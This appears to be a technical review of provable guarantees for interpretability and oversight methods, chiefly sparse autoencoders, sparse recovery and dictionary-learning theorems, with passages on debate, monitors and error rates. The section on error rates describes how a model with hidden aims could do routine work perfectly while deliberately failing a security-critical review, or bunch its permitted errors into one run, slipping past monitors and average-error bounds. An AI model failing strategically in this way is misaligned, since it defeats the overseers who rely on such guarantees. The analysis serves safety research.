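# Provable guarantees for interpretability and oversight methods that work in practice

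## What counts as a guarantee for a learned system

A provable guarantee for an artificial intelligence system is a theorem that the system, or a method for inspecting or supervising it, stays within a stated limit whenever a given condition holds. Such theorems are hard to prove for neural networks because nobody writes down what a network should compute. Developers instead design the training process that produces the network's abilities. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind those abilities, and in almost all cases they don't.

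Researchers have built tools for looking inside trained networks (interpretability) and for judging or controlling what they produce (oversight). Many of these tools do well in experiments, but far fewer come with a proof of when they work.

### The methods

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small auxiliary network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use SAEs to find out which concepts a model represents, and sometimes to change its behaviour. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that Anthropic found in one of its models and amplified until the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every answer. They concede that simpler methods are better than SAEs at detecting a concept the researcher can name beforehand, but argue that SAEs are most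 useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

Researchers use circuit analysis to find the part of a network, called a circuit, that produces a given behaviour. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes a circuit as a subgraph of components and interactions supporting a specific computation. The analysis is usually meant to explain the behaviour, but it can also lead to repair. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated version of the technique to locate groups of features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that were responsible for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give harmful advice against its training.

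Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that the judge could not check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains the hope that each system will expose the other's errors, so that honest answers earn the most reward.

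In weak supervision, also called weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker model or less able people and hope that it becomes more accurate than its teacher. Like debate, this matters because the available teachers may eventually know less than the model they teach.

A monitor is a program that reads a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activations and raises an alarm. Developers use monitors while a model is in use, to catch bad actions that training failed to prevent.

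### Features and superposition

Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of numbers, called the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Most theory models a feature as a direction in this space, and the activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

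A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but when they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon.

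When feature directions overlap, they interfere, so a readout along one direction also picks up any neighbouring features that are active. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse. Suppose two features share a single line, one pointing right and the other left. A positive value then means the first feature is active and a negative value means the second is, and the scheme fails only when both are active and partly cancel. If each is independently active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one input in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a nonlinear readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

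An SAE tries to undo the packing. Its usual form is

z = ReLU(Ex + b),  x̂ = Dz + c,  loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is an activation vector from the model under study. The encoder applies the matrix E and the offset b to x, and the function ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list of coefficients, z, is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a column of D and adds up the results with the offset c to get x̂, an approximation of x. The columns of D form the dictionary, the set of candidate feature directions, and there are normally more of them than x has entries. Training lowers the loss, which has two parts. The reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between x and x̂. The sparsity penalty ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and the constant λ sets the penalty's weight in the loss. Some SAEs replace the penalty with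 TopK, which keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

The loss in this formula favours accurate copies made from few directions, without referring to the features that the network uses. Researchers hope that the best way to make such copies is to find those features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" in the field: a complete, human-readable list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. A list of directions that only compress well would not provide that guarantee. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues weighed three working definitions without committing to any, and more than two years later Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal one.

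### Four kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a toy network might have two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its one hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and its output is 1 plus four times that value. Since a + b is at most 2, the hidden unit is at most 1 and the output is at most 5. This proves the bound for infinitely many inputs without running the network. Such a proof requires a specification, which is a formal statement of the property to prove. A property like "the reply contains no harmful advice" is hard to specify formally, unlike "the output never exceeds 5."

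A statistical guarantee uses a sample to bound an error rate. Suppose testers draw 3,000 attempted acts of sabotage at random from a large pool and a monitor catches every one. If the monitor's true miss rate were one in a thousand, it would catch all 3,000 just under 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497). The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. This bound applies to attempts from the same pool and doesn't cover an attacker who uses a new method.

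An asymptotic or equilibrium guarantee concerns where a process ends up, either once it has enough of a resource such as training time, data or network capacity, or once the players of a game have settled into their best strategies. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has put guarantees of this kind at the centre of its alignment research. Christiano (2021), in *Low-Stakes Alignment*, gives a simple example. An AI system makes T decisions in a row while its developers keep retraining it on the results. The largest loss any single decision can cause is ρ, and k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the bound on the total grows only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Any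 early decision could still cause a loss as large as ρ.

The equilibrium form of this guarantee applies to the equilibrium of a game instead of to long-run behavior. At an equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to another policy. A theorem about debate might establish that debaters at equilibrium give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, but it would not establish whether any actual training run reaches an equilibrium.

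The weakest kind is a heuristic estimate, an unproven best guess that follows from the structure of a problem and stays open to revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates it with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so the heuristic is to treat the two events provisionally as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives an expected count of about N/ln²N pairs. Known corrections raise that figure by some 30%, and the result agrees with the numerical data. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The estimate itself does not reveal this error, so someone has to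 notice it.

### Where the theorem meets the network

Each of these results is about a mathematical object that people then use to represent a real system. Christiano's bound shows how much the two can differ. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, satisfies such a bound when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano acknowledges this and argues, plausibly but without a proof, that something similar should hold as long as training can find a well-behaved model about as easily as a badly behaved one.

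Similar gaps appear across the methods. The circuit-tracing procedure in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought* runs on a replacement model, in which sparse components replace some of the original layers, so even a flawless statement about the resulting graph would be about the replacement. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies simple networks with random weights and lists learned weights among the key remaining challenges. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda describes a significant gap between typical training setups and the theoretical models of them. The unexplained items it lists include routine matters such as why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others.

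*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains why no theorem can do without assumptions for an agent that learns purely by trial and error. Any action the agent has not yet tried could be a disaster, and it has no way to tell which. Some knowledge has to come from outside, which in that paper means from a supervisor the agent can ask.

To evaluate a guarantee, it helps to ask what it assumes, what it proves, and whether anyone can check the assumption on a real model. For the monitor with 3,000 clean tests, the assumption is that future attempts come from the same pool as the tested ones, and the conclusion is a miss rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Testers can verify how they drew their sample, but not what next year's attackers will try. Shi and colleagues stress that feature recovery theorems depend on the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values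 and the amount of error tolerated, and that two bounds which seem to contradict each other often just differ on these points. Checking the assumed distribution is even harder than checking the monitor's assumption, because the features of a trained network are usually unknown and there is nothing to compare the distribution against.

### What an error rate permits

Many guarantees for learned systems cover a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is the error rate. If ε = 0.001, at most one case in a thousand goes wrong, which still allows up to a thousand failures in a million cases.

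Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions, and each fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over 5,000 actions, it is more than 99%. To reduce the risk over 1,000 actions to 1%, the failure probability per action has to fall to about 0.00001. Confirming a rate that low by sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

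The chance of any failure in a thousand actions depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose the error rate ε is 0.1%. If either every action fails or none does, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, though that failure would be total. If exactly one action in every thousand fails, the chance is 100%. Both cases have the same ε, so the error rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

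An error rate also doesn't specify which cases fail. If one of an agent's 1,000 actions is reviewing a change to security-critical code and the other 999 are routine, a random failure rate of 0.001 spoils the review one time in a thousand. A capable model with hidden aims could do the 999 routine jobs perfectly and fail the review every time, with the same error rate. UK AISI points out in its agenda that standard learning theory treats the ε failures as randomly distributed over the data, while the worst case for safety is a model that can control them strategically.

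Whether a bound on the average error rate is enough depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. In such situations, an error rate is the right quantity to bound, and there is time to correct failures by retraining. When one action can do irreversible harm, good average behaviour gives little assurance of safety.

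Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst effect available to the system, because they have no good way of telling where human judgement will miss an error or what the error will lead to. Safety then requires a setting in which real damage takes several bad actions within one run. If it takes five, and errors occur at random at a rate of 0.001, a run of 1,000 actions has about a 0.4% chance of containing at least five errors, and these would still have to be errors that cause damage together. These odds don't apply to a model that can choose when to fail. If the only limit on it is an average error rate of 0.001 over 10,000 actions, it can make all ten permitted errors in one run.

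## Recovering a sparse code when the dictionary is known

An SAE has to learn a dictionary and find the sparse code for each activation vector. In the early 2000s, signal-processing researchers proved worst-case guarantees for finding the code when the dictionary is already known.

In sparse recovery, x is a vector with m entries and D is a known dictionary with n columns, where n is larger than m. The vector satisfies x = Dz for some code z with at most k nonzero entries, and the task is to find z from x and D. This gives m equations in n unknowns, so infinitely many codes fit, but there may be only one with at most k nonzero entries.

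Applying this theory to a neural network assumes that activations are sums of feature directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and the activations for the first two roughly added up to those for the third. Further examples, ten in all, supported the pattern, which is encouraging but a small test of a general claim.

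### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose two different codes, z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns of D is linearly dependent. The spark of D is the size of the smallest such set. If k is less than half the spark, no two different k-sparse codes can produce the same x. This uniqueness result goes back to *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003).

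The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network has a spark of 3, because no two of its five directions lie on one line but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. One active feature is therefore always identifiable, but two are not, since any pair of the directions can reproduce any point in the plane if coefficients may be negative.

In m dimensions, any m + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. Randomly drawn directions reach this maximum, so in 768 dimensions every code with up to 384 active directions is unique. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is usually intractable, though, and knowing that a code is unique doesn't provide a way to find it. Trying every set of 40 directions out of 4,096 would take more than 10⁹⁶ attempts.

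Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap (the absolute inner product) between any two different columns of D, once all columns have length 1. It also gives a lower limit on the spark. Suppose p columns cancel, and pick the one with the largest weight. The other p − 1 columns have to cancel it, and each contributes at most μ times that weight along its direction. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. The code is therefore unique whenever

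k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Elad proved that, under the same condition, an efficient method called basis pursuit finds the code. It picks the code with the smallest ‖z‖₁ among all those with Dz = x, which is a linear programme that standard software solves quickly. To see why this favours the true code, suppose x is a single column d₁. The true code has a single coefficient of 1, so its ‖z‖₁ is 1. Every other column overlaps d₁ by at most μ, so a code built only from other columns has ‖z‖₁ of at least 1/μ.

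Greedy methods have a similar guarantee. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the code by repeatedly adding the direction that best matches the part of the signal not yet explained. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gave a single condition under which both this method and basis pursuit succeed. It also introduced cumulative coherence, which sums one direction's overlaps with a set of others, so conditions based on it are less strict when only a few overlaps are large.

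When a dictionary has more directions (n) than dimensions (m), its coherence is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), a standard result called the Welch bound. For 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, this is about 0.033. Even a dictionary with this minimum coherence would need k < 15.9, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active directions. If the directions are random, the closest of the 8.4 million pairs typically overlaps by about 0.19, which lowers the limit to 3. If a learned dictionary contains just one pair of near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9, the limit is 1. Recovery may still succeed above these limits, but the coherence guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

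### How many dimensions are enough

The coherence argument is pessimistic because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the largest one, and assumes that they all add up. Overlaps with different signs often cancel. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition that allows for this, now known as the restricted isometry property, or RIP. For each k, they define δₖ as the smallest number for which

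(1 − δₖ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖z‖²

holds for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. A small δₖ means that D nearly preserves the length of all such codes, even though it must send some denser codes to zero.

If δ₂ₖ < 1, two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same x, because their difference would be a nonzero 2k-sparse vector that D maps to zero. Basis pursuit needs a somewhat stricter condition. If δₖ + δ₂ₖ + δ₃ₖ < 1/4, it recovers every k-sparse code exactly.

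A random dictionary satisfies conditions of this kind once m exceeds some constant times k·ln(n/k). For one fixed set of k columns, the probability that a random D badly distorts the length of some code on that set falls exponentially as m grows. There are roughly (en/k)ᵏ such sets, where e ≈ 2.718, so m must be large enough that this probability stays small when multiplied by the number of sets. The logarithm of (en/k)ᵏ is k·ln(n/k) + k, which gives the k·ln(n/k) scaling.

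For 4,096 directions with k = 40, k·ln(n/k) is 40 × ln(102.4), or about 185. A layer with 768 dimensions has about four times that number, but whether that is enough depends on the constant. The constant in the original proof is so unfavourable that, with half as many dimensions as directions, Candes and Tao can guarantee recovery only if at most 0.023% of the entries are nonzero, which is less than one active direction out of 4,096. They describe their bounds as overly pessimistic. In their experiments at the same ratio, ℓ1 minimisation worked until about 17% of the entries were nonzero, which would be around 700 directions.

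In simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery became reliable at about 2k·ln(n/k) dimensions. By that rule, recovering 40 active directions takes about 370 of the 768 dimensions.

Dictionaries of the size researchers train also pass this test. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,896 directions on a 768-dimensional layer of the small language model GPT-2, and about 36 directions were active on average. Twice k·ln(n/k) is about 440, which is below the layer's 768 dimensions. The coherence guarantee covers at most 14 active directions, well short of 36. Making the dictionary ten times larger would add only 2.3k to k·ln(n/k).

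Recovery may therefore be possible at realistic sizes if the learned dictionary behaves like a random one, but this is hard to confirm. Although coherence is easy to compute, its guarantee is too weak to help. Checking RIP directly would require testing every set of k columns, so researchers have measured only approximate versions on real models. A network may well give related concepts similar directions, which is also a reason to doubt that its dictionary behaves like a random one.

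The favourable count also applies only to nonlinear methods. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. A linear readout needs about 20,000, according to a bound they take from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for a linear readout.

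### Why one pass through an encoder is not enough

Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE instead uses a trained encoder, ReLU(Ex + b), to compute the code in one pass. The accuracy lost by doing this is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap can't be zero when there are more directions than dimensions and two or more can be active together, even if D satisfies RIP and a slower method could recover every code.

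A small case illustrates the main idea. Three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two are active, with nonnegative coefficients. The code is easy to read off because every point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a combination of those two. Let e₁ be the encoder row for the first feature. We omit the offset b for simplicity.

1. When only the first feature is active, with coefficient 1, the output must be 1. So e₁·d₁ = 1.
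2. When the first and second features are both active with coefficient 1, the output must still be 1. So e₁·d₁ + e₁·d₂ = 1, which forces e₁·d₂ = 0.
3. The same argument for the first and third features forces e₁·d₃ = 0.
4. The only vector in a plane that is perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃ is zero. But then e₁·d₁ = 0, which contradicts step 1.

The general proof works the same way. To recover every pair of features correctly, the n × n matrix ED must have nonzero entries on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a matrix has rank n, meaning it preserves n independent dimensions. But D first compresses the code from n numbers to m, so ED has rank at most m. Adding a ReLU doesn't help, because the argument uses only outputs that should be positive, and ReLU leaves those unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues note that the result also extends to encoders with an offset.

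The theorem shows that at least one sparse code comes out wrong, but it doesn't bound the size of the error or how often errors occur. Earlier theorems, including work by Rangamani and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, showed that encoders of this type recover sparse codes with high probability. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those results assume that codes come from a random distribution and that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary, and that they often allow approximate answers. The new theorem requires exact answers for every possible code.

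A calculation shows how both can be true. Take 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with ten active at coefficient 1. Let the encoder measure the overlap of x with each direction and count the direction as active if the result exceeds 0.5. For an inactive direction, the result is the sum of ten small overlaps with random signs, typically about √(10/768), or 0.11. A false alarm needs more than four times that amount, and only about 2% of random codes produce one. But someone could choose an inactive direction and activate the ten directions that overlap it most. Those overlaps each average about 0.11 and all have the same sign, so the inactive direction scores about 1.1 and looks fully active.

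The encoder therefore gets the active set right for about 98% of random codes but fails badly on some chosen ones. Features in a real network are not independent, because related concepts tend to appear together, so this success rate may overstate how well an encoder does there.

The theorem also doesn't cover more elaborate encoders, such as those with an extra hidden layer or those that refine their answer over several steps, because its rank argument doesn't apply to them. O'Neill and colleagues tested some alternatives on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient, which pairs every true feature with a learned one and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, per-input sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. In a larger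 test with 1,000 features, where the encoders trained on the true codes, an encoder with a hidden layer again beat the SAE's encoder, by a slightly wider margin than in the small test.

Their results on GPT-2 were less clear-cut. They had GPT-4o write an explanation of each feature and then tested how well the explanation predicted the feature's activity. The median score was 0.83 for features from the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for those from the SAE. Per-input sparse coding also scored around 0.6, although it should in principle infer codes more accurately. They attribute its low score to suboptimal training, which is plausible but untested.

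### Sparse autoencoders against per-input optimisation

An SAE can also fail because its dictionary is wrong, and then a better encoder won't help much. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tries to separate dictionary errors from encoder errors, using artificial data whose true dictionary and codes are known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew random dictionaries with up to 10,000 directions and gave each active feature a strength between 0 and 1. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list. In the main test, it appeared only with features from the second half, so every test combination involving it was new.

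The study compares several SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that starts from an empty code and improves it over 100 or more steps for each input. One version uses the true dictionary, which shows what is achievable. Another, DL-FISTA, learns the dictionary by alternating between computing codes and updating its directions.

With the true dictionary, FISTA's correlation score rose sharply to near 1 once the number of dimensions passed about 2k·ln(n/k). SAEs levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even with far more dimensions than recovery requires. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA improved from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data.

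A stronger encoder didn't solve the problem of new combinations either. In a toy example with three features, adding a hidden layer to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect on familiar combinations. But on the combination missing from training, the encoder assigned every point to a pair of features that had appeared together in training. FISTA doesn't depend on past combinations, because it uses only the current input and the dictionary.

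On real language models the differences are much smaller. Nobody has the true features of such a model, so the researchers trained simple classifiers on each method's codes and compared their accuracy on eight text-classification datasets:

| Model | DL-FISTA | SAE | Classifier on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

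DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma, but it beat the raw activations by only about 0.2 points on either model. None of these datasets withholds known combinations of concepts, so they don't test the failure that the artificial data exposed.

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary caused the SAEs' low scores, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. Scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAE's learned dictionary, not its encoder.

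The paper's results support a weaker version of that claim. With 5,000 features, tuning FISTA's sparsity penalty raised the score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, so replacing the encoder helped somewhat. TopK SAEs are a clearer exception. With 100 features, their dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match), and FISTA scored about 0.87 with that dictionary. TopK's encoder picked the wrong features about half the time, which suggests the encoder was the main problem there. The paper is inconsistent about larger sizes. According to the text, TopK's advantage disappears, but a figure caption reports similarities above 0.9 throughout.

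Learning the dictionary is still the larger problem in most of these experiments, and optimising the code for each input doesn't solve it. The directions DL-FISTA learned had a similarity above 0.9 with the true ones for 100 features, but only about 0.25 for 5,000. At 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's correlation score fell to about 0.3, while FISTA with the true dictionary stayed above 0.95 on familiar combinations.

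## Theorems on when sparse autoencoders learn the true features

When the dictionary is unknown, the data must determine both the feature directions and the codes. Suppose activations lie in a plane and mix two features. If both features are always active, the data form a cloud that many pairs of directions can explain. If each feature is often absent, many points lie exactly along one of the two true directions, so both directions are visible in a plot of the data. Theorems on dictionary learning formalize this observation by giving conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data.

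### What classical dictionary learning proved

Spielman and colleagues (2012) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that accurately recovers both the dictionary and the codes if the codes are sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this result also assumes a random model of the codes. In this model, each feature is active independently at random, and an active feature's coefficient is either drawn from a normal distribution or set to plus or minus one.

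In 2010, Gribonval and Schnass derived conditions for a dictionary to be a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it and its codes lowers the loss. The conditions don't require a model of how the data arose, but a dictionary that meets them may not be the best one overall. Later papers disagree about how many directions the dictionary can have. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes it as complete, with exactly as many directions as dimensions, which would exclude superposition. Chen and colleagues describe it as having at least as many directions as dimensions.

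Classical results of this kind usually assume the number of features is known, but nobody knows that number for a language model. They also concern idealised optimisation problems or purpose-built algorithms rather than SAE training. Two papers from 2025 try to prove that SAEs themselves recover the true features.

### The right dictionary with the wrong codes

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a stripped-down SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. Its decoder is the transpose of its encoder, so one matrix W does both jobs:

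ẑ = ReLU(Wx),  x̂ = Wᵀẑ

The activation is x = Dz, and each entry of the true code z is independently zero with probability S. Feature directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, like the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. The paper's first theorem gives a closed-form optimum for the reconstruction loss, W = Dᵀ, up to reordering and unused units. An SAE at this optimum has learned every feature direction, but its codes can still be wrong.

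In one of the paper's examples, three features lie in a two-dimensional space. The first lies along the horizontal axis, the second points up and the third points down. Their true coefficients are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8).

1. The second and third features partly cancel, so the activation is x = (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2).
2. The encoder measures the overlap of x with each direction, which gives (0.5, 0.2, −0.2).
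3. ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, and the SAE reports (0.5, 0.2, 0).

Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. The second feature is the strongest, but the SAE represents it as weaker than the first. The third disappears, which they call feature vanishing. A sparsity penalty also makes SAEs underestimate coefficients, but there is no penalty here, so the shrinkage comes entirely from the overlap between directions.

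In this example, (0.5, 0.2, 0) produces exactly the same activation as the true code, so the reconstruction loss is zero, but the squared error in the coefficients is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Cui and colleagues give a general formula for the difference between these two losses. At W = Dᵀ, the difference is eᵀ(DᵀD − I)e, where e is the error in the code and I is the identity matrix, so it depends on how much the directions overlap. No encoder could have done better here, because the two codes can't be told apart from the activation alone.

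In a second example, the encoder does fail. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the true coefficients are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the activation unchanged and gives (0.4, 0.2, 0), the sparsest nonnegative code that fits. Optimising the code for this input would find it, but the SAE's one-pass encoder outputs (0.3, 0, 0), losing the second feature as well as the third. This is another instance of the amortisation gap.

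The closed-form theorem is sound for opposite pairs, where reconstruction is exact, but its proof has a gap for larger polygons. The proof assumes W is optimal once the reconstruction error averages to zero, but that doesn't guarantee the squared error is minimised. Suppose the first two features are active with coefficient 1, using the same three directions. The encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder reconstructs only half of x. Making all weights 1% larger lowers the squared error on this input from 0.25 to 0.24, and raises it from 0 to just 0.0004 on an input with one active feature. A small enough increase therefore lowers the average loss however rare the two-feature inputs are, so Dᵀ isn't the exact optimum. Larger weights still don't recover the vanished feature, because scaling an output of zero leaves it at zero.

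Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. If no two directions have a positive overlap, the encoder's output is positive only for that feature, and nothing shrinks or vanishes. They also state that the solution is then unique when the SAE has exactly as many units as there are features. In the published proof, they work this out for two features at right angles and extend it to all dictionaries without further argument.

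The limit is demanding. With 200 features, only about 31% of the nonzero activations contain a single feature at S = 0.99, compared with about 90% at S = 0.999. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had about 36 active directions per input, which is far from the limit this theorem assumes.

The paper concludes that full disentanglement is mathematically impossible at realistic sparsity. That is reasonable if full disentanglement means recovering every coefficient exactly. But the result doesn't rule out an SAE identifying which features are active, because the paper analyses an encoder with no offset. An encoder with an offset can ignore small overlaps, as in the earlier calculation with random directions.

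As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction loss toward dimensions that carry fewer overlapping features. On the language model Pythia-160M, they scored features by how accurately a written explanation predicts a feature's activity, much as O'Neill and colleagues did. Reweighting raised the average accuracy across the model's 12 layers by 3.8 percentage points, but this doesn't establish that the SAE recovered more of the true features.

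### When sparse mixtures identify their features

Chen and colleagues allow several features to be active at once and try to prove that training finds them all. They write the data as

X = HV.

Each of the N rows of X is one token's activation vector, which has d entries. V is the dictionary, with one row for each of n features. Each row of H is one token's sparse code, with nonnegative coefficients. In the paper's example, a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window leads a model to predict "burglary", and the activation before that word mixes the two clues.

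Many pairs H and V give the same X. Reordering the features makes no difference, and neither does doubling a direction while halving its coefficients. A feature can also split into several near-copies, each used for some of the tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore call a dictionary identifiable if every alternative that meets their conditions has the same directions, or splits each direction into a group whose positive combination approximately restores it. The number of features need not be known. They prove that such a dictionary exists under four conditions:

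- Each token contains at most s features, where s stays constant as n grows.
- A feature's average coefficient, over the tokens that contain it, doesn't shrink towards zero.
- No feature appears too often together with any other. Among tokens containing feature i, the share that also contain feature j must be far below 1/√n for every pair.
- The overlap between any two directions tends to zero as the problem grows.

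The proof constructs a linear transformation that approximately undoes H and so recovers V from X. Averaging all the tokens that contain one feature gives a rough idea of how this can work. That feature is present in every token, while the others vary from token to token and get diluted. But another feature that is present in most of these tokens would also remain in the average.

With 256 features, the co-occurrence threshold 1/√n is 1/16, or 6.25%. If each token contains three features picked at random, a token that contains one feature has a 2/255 chance, about 0.8%, of also containing any particular other feature, which is below the threshold. With a million features, the threshold is 0.1%. Random features would meet it even more easily, but real concepts are correlated. Far more than 0.1% of texts about San Francisco mention California, and one such pair violates the condition because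 it must hold for every pair.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold using an SAE with 2,048 units on artificial data with n = 256 features in d = 48 dimensions and three features per token. They counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.946 with it. The share of recovered features fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n. The distribution of the units' best similarities had a clear peak of well-aligned directions below the threshold but not at it. These results support the theory at a small scale, on data built from random directions.

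### Training by adjusting biases

To find the dictionary, Chen and colleagues replace the sparsity penalty with direct control over how often each unit is active. Each unit has a target frequency and its own bias, which is its entry in the encoder's offset b. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm checks how often the unit has been active and changes only its bias:

- If the unit is active more often than its target, the algorithm lowers the bias by a small fraction of the unit's largest recent value.
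- If the unit is almost never active, the algorithm raises the bias by a small fraction of the average largest value in its group.

An ordinary optimiser trains the remaining parameters on the reconstruction loss alone. The full version, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different targets because some features are common and others rare. The default is ten groups, with targets falling from 10% to 0.1% of inputs.

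The recovery theorem, Theorem 6.1 in the paper, covers a simplified version with one group. It also assumes that the entries of V are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the feature directions are random. The theorem requires three further conditions and a lower limit on the learning rate.

The first is on width. The SAE needs roughly

M ≥ n · (1/p)^(1/h²)

units, where p is the target frequency and h measures the strength of the weakest feature. More exactly, h is a coefficient that each feature reaches or exceeds in a non-negligible share of the tokens that contain it. If every token has s equally strong features, then 1/h² = s, and the required width grows exponentially with s.

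The bias has to lie in a range that corresponds to a target frequency of

1/n ≪ p ≪ min(n^(−(1 + h⋆²)/2), d/n).

Here h⋆ grows as the coefficients become more spread out. For the artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions, h⋆ is 1/√3, so p should lie between about 0.4% and 2.5%. The co-occurrence test used p = 1%. If p is too high, a unit is active on many inputs that don't contain its feature.

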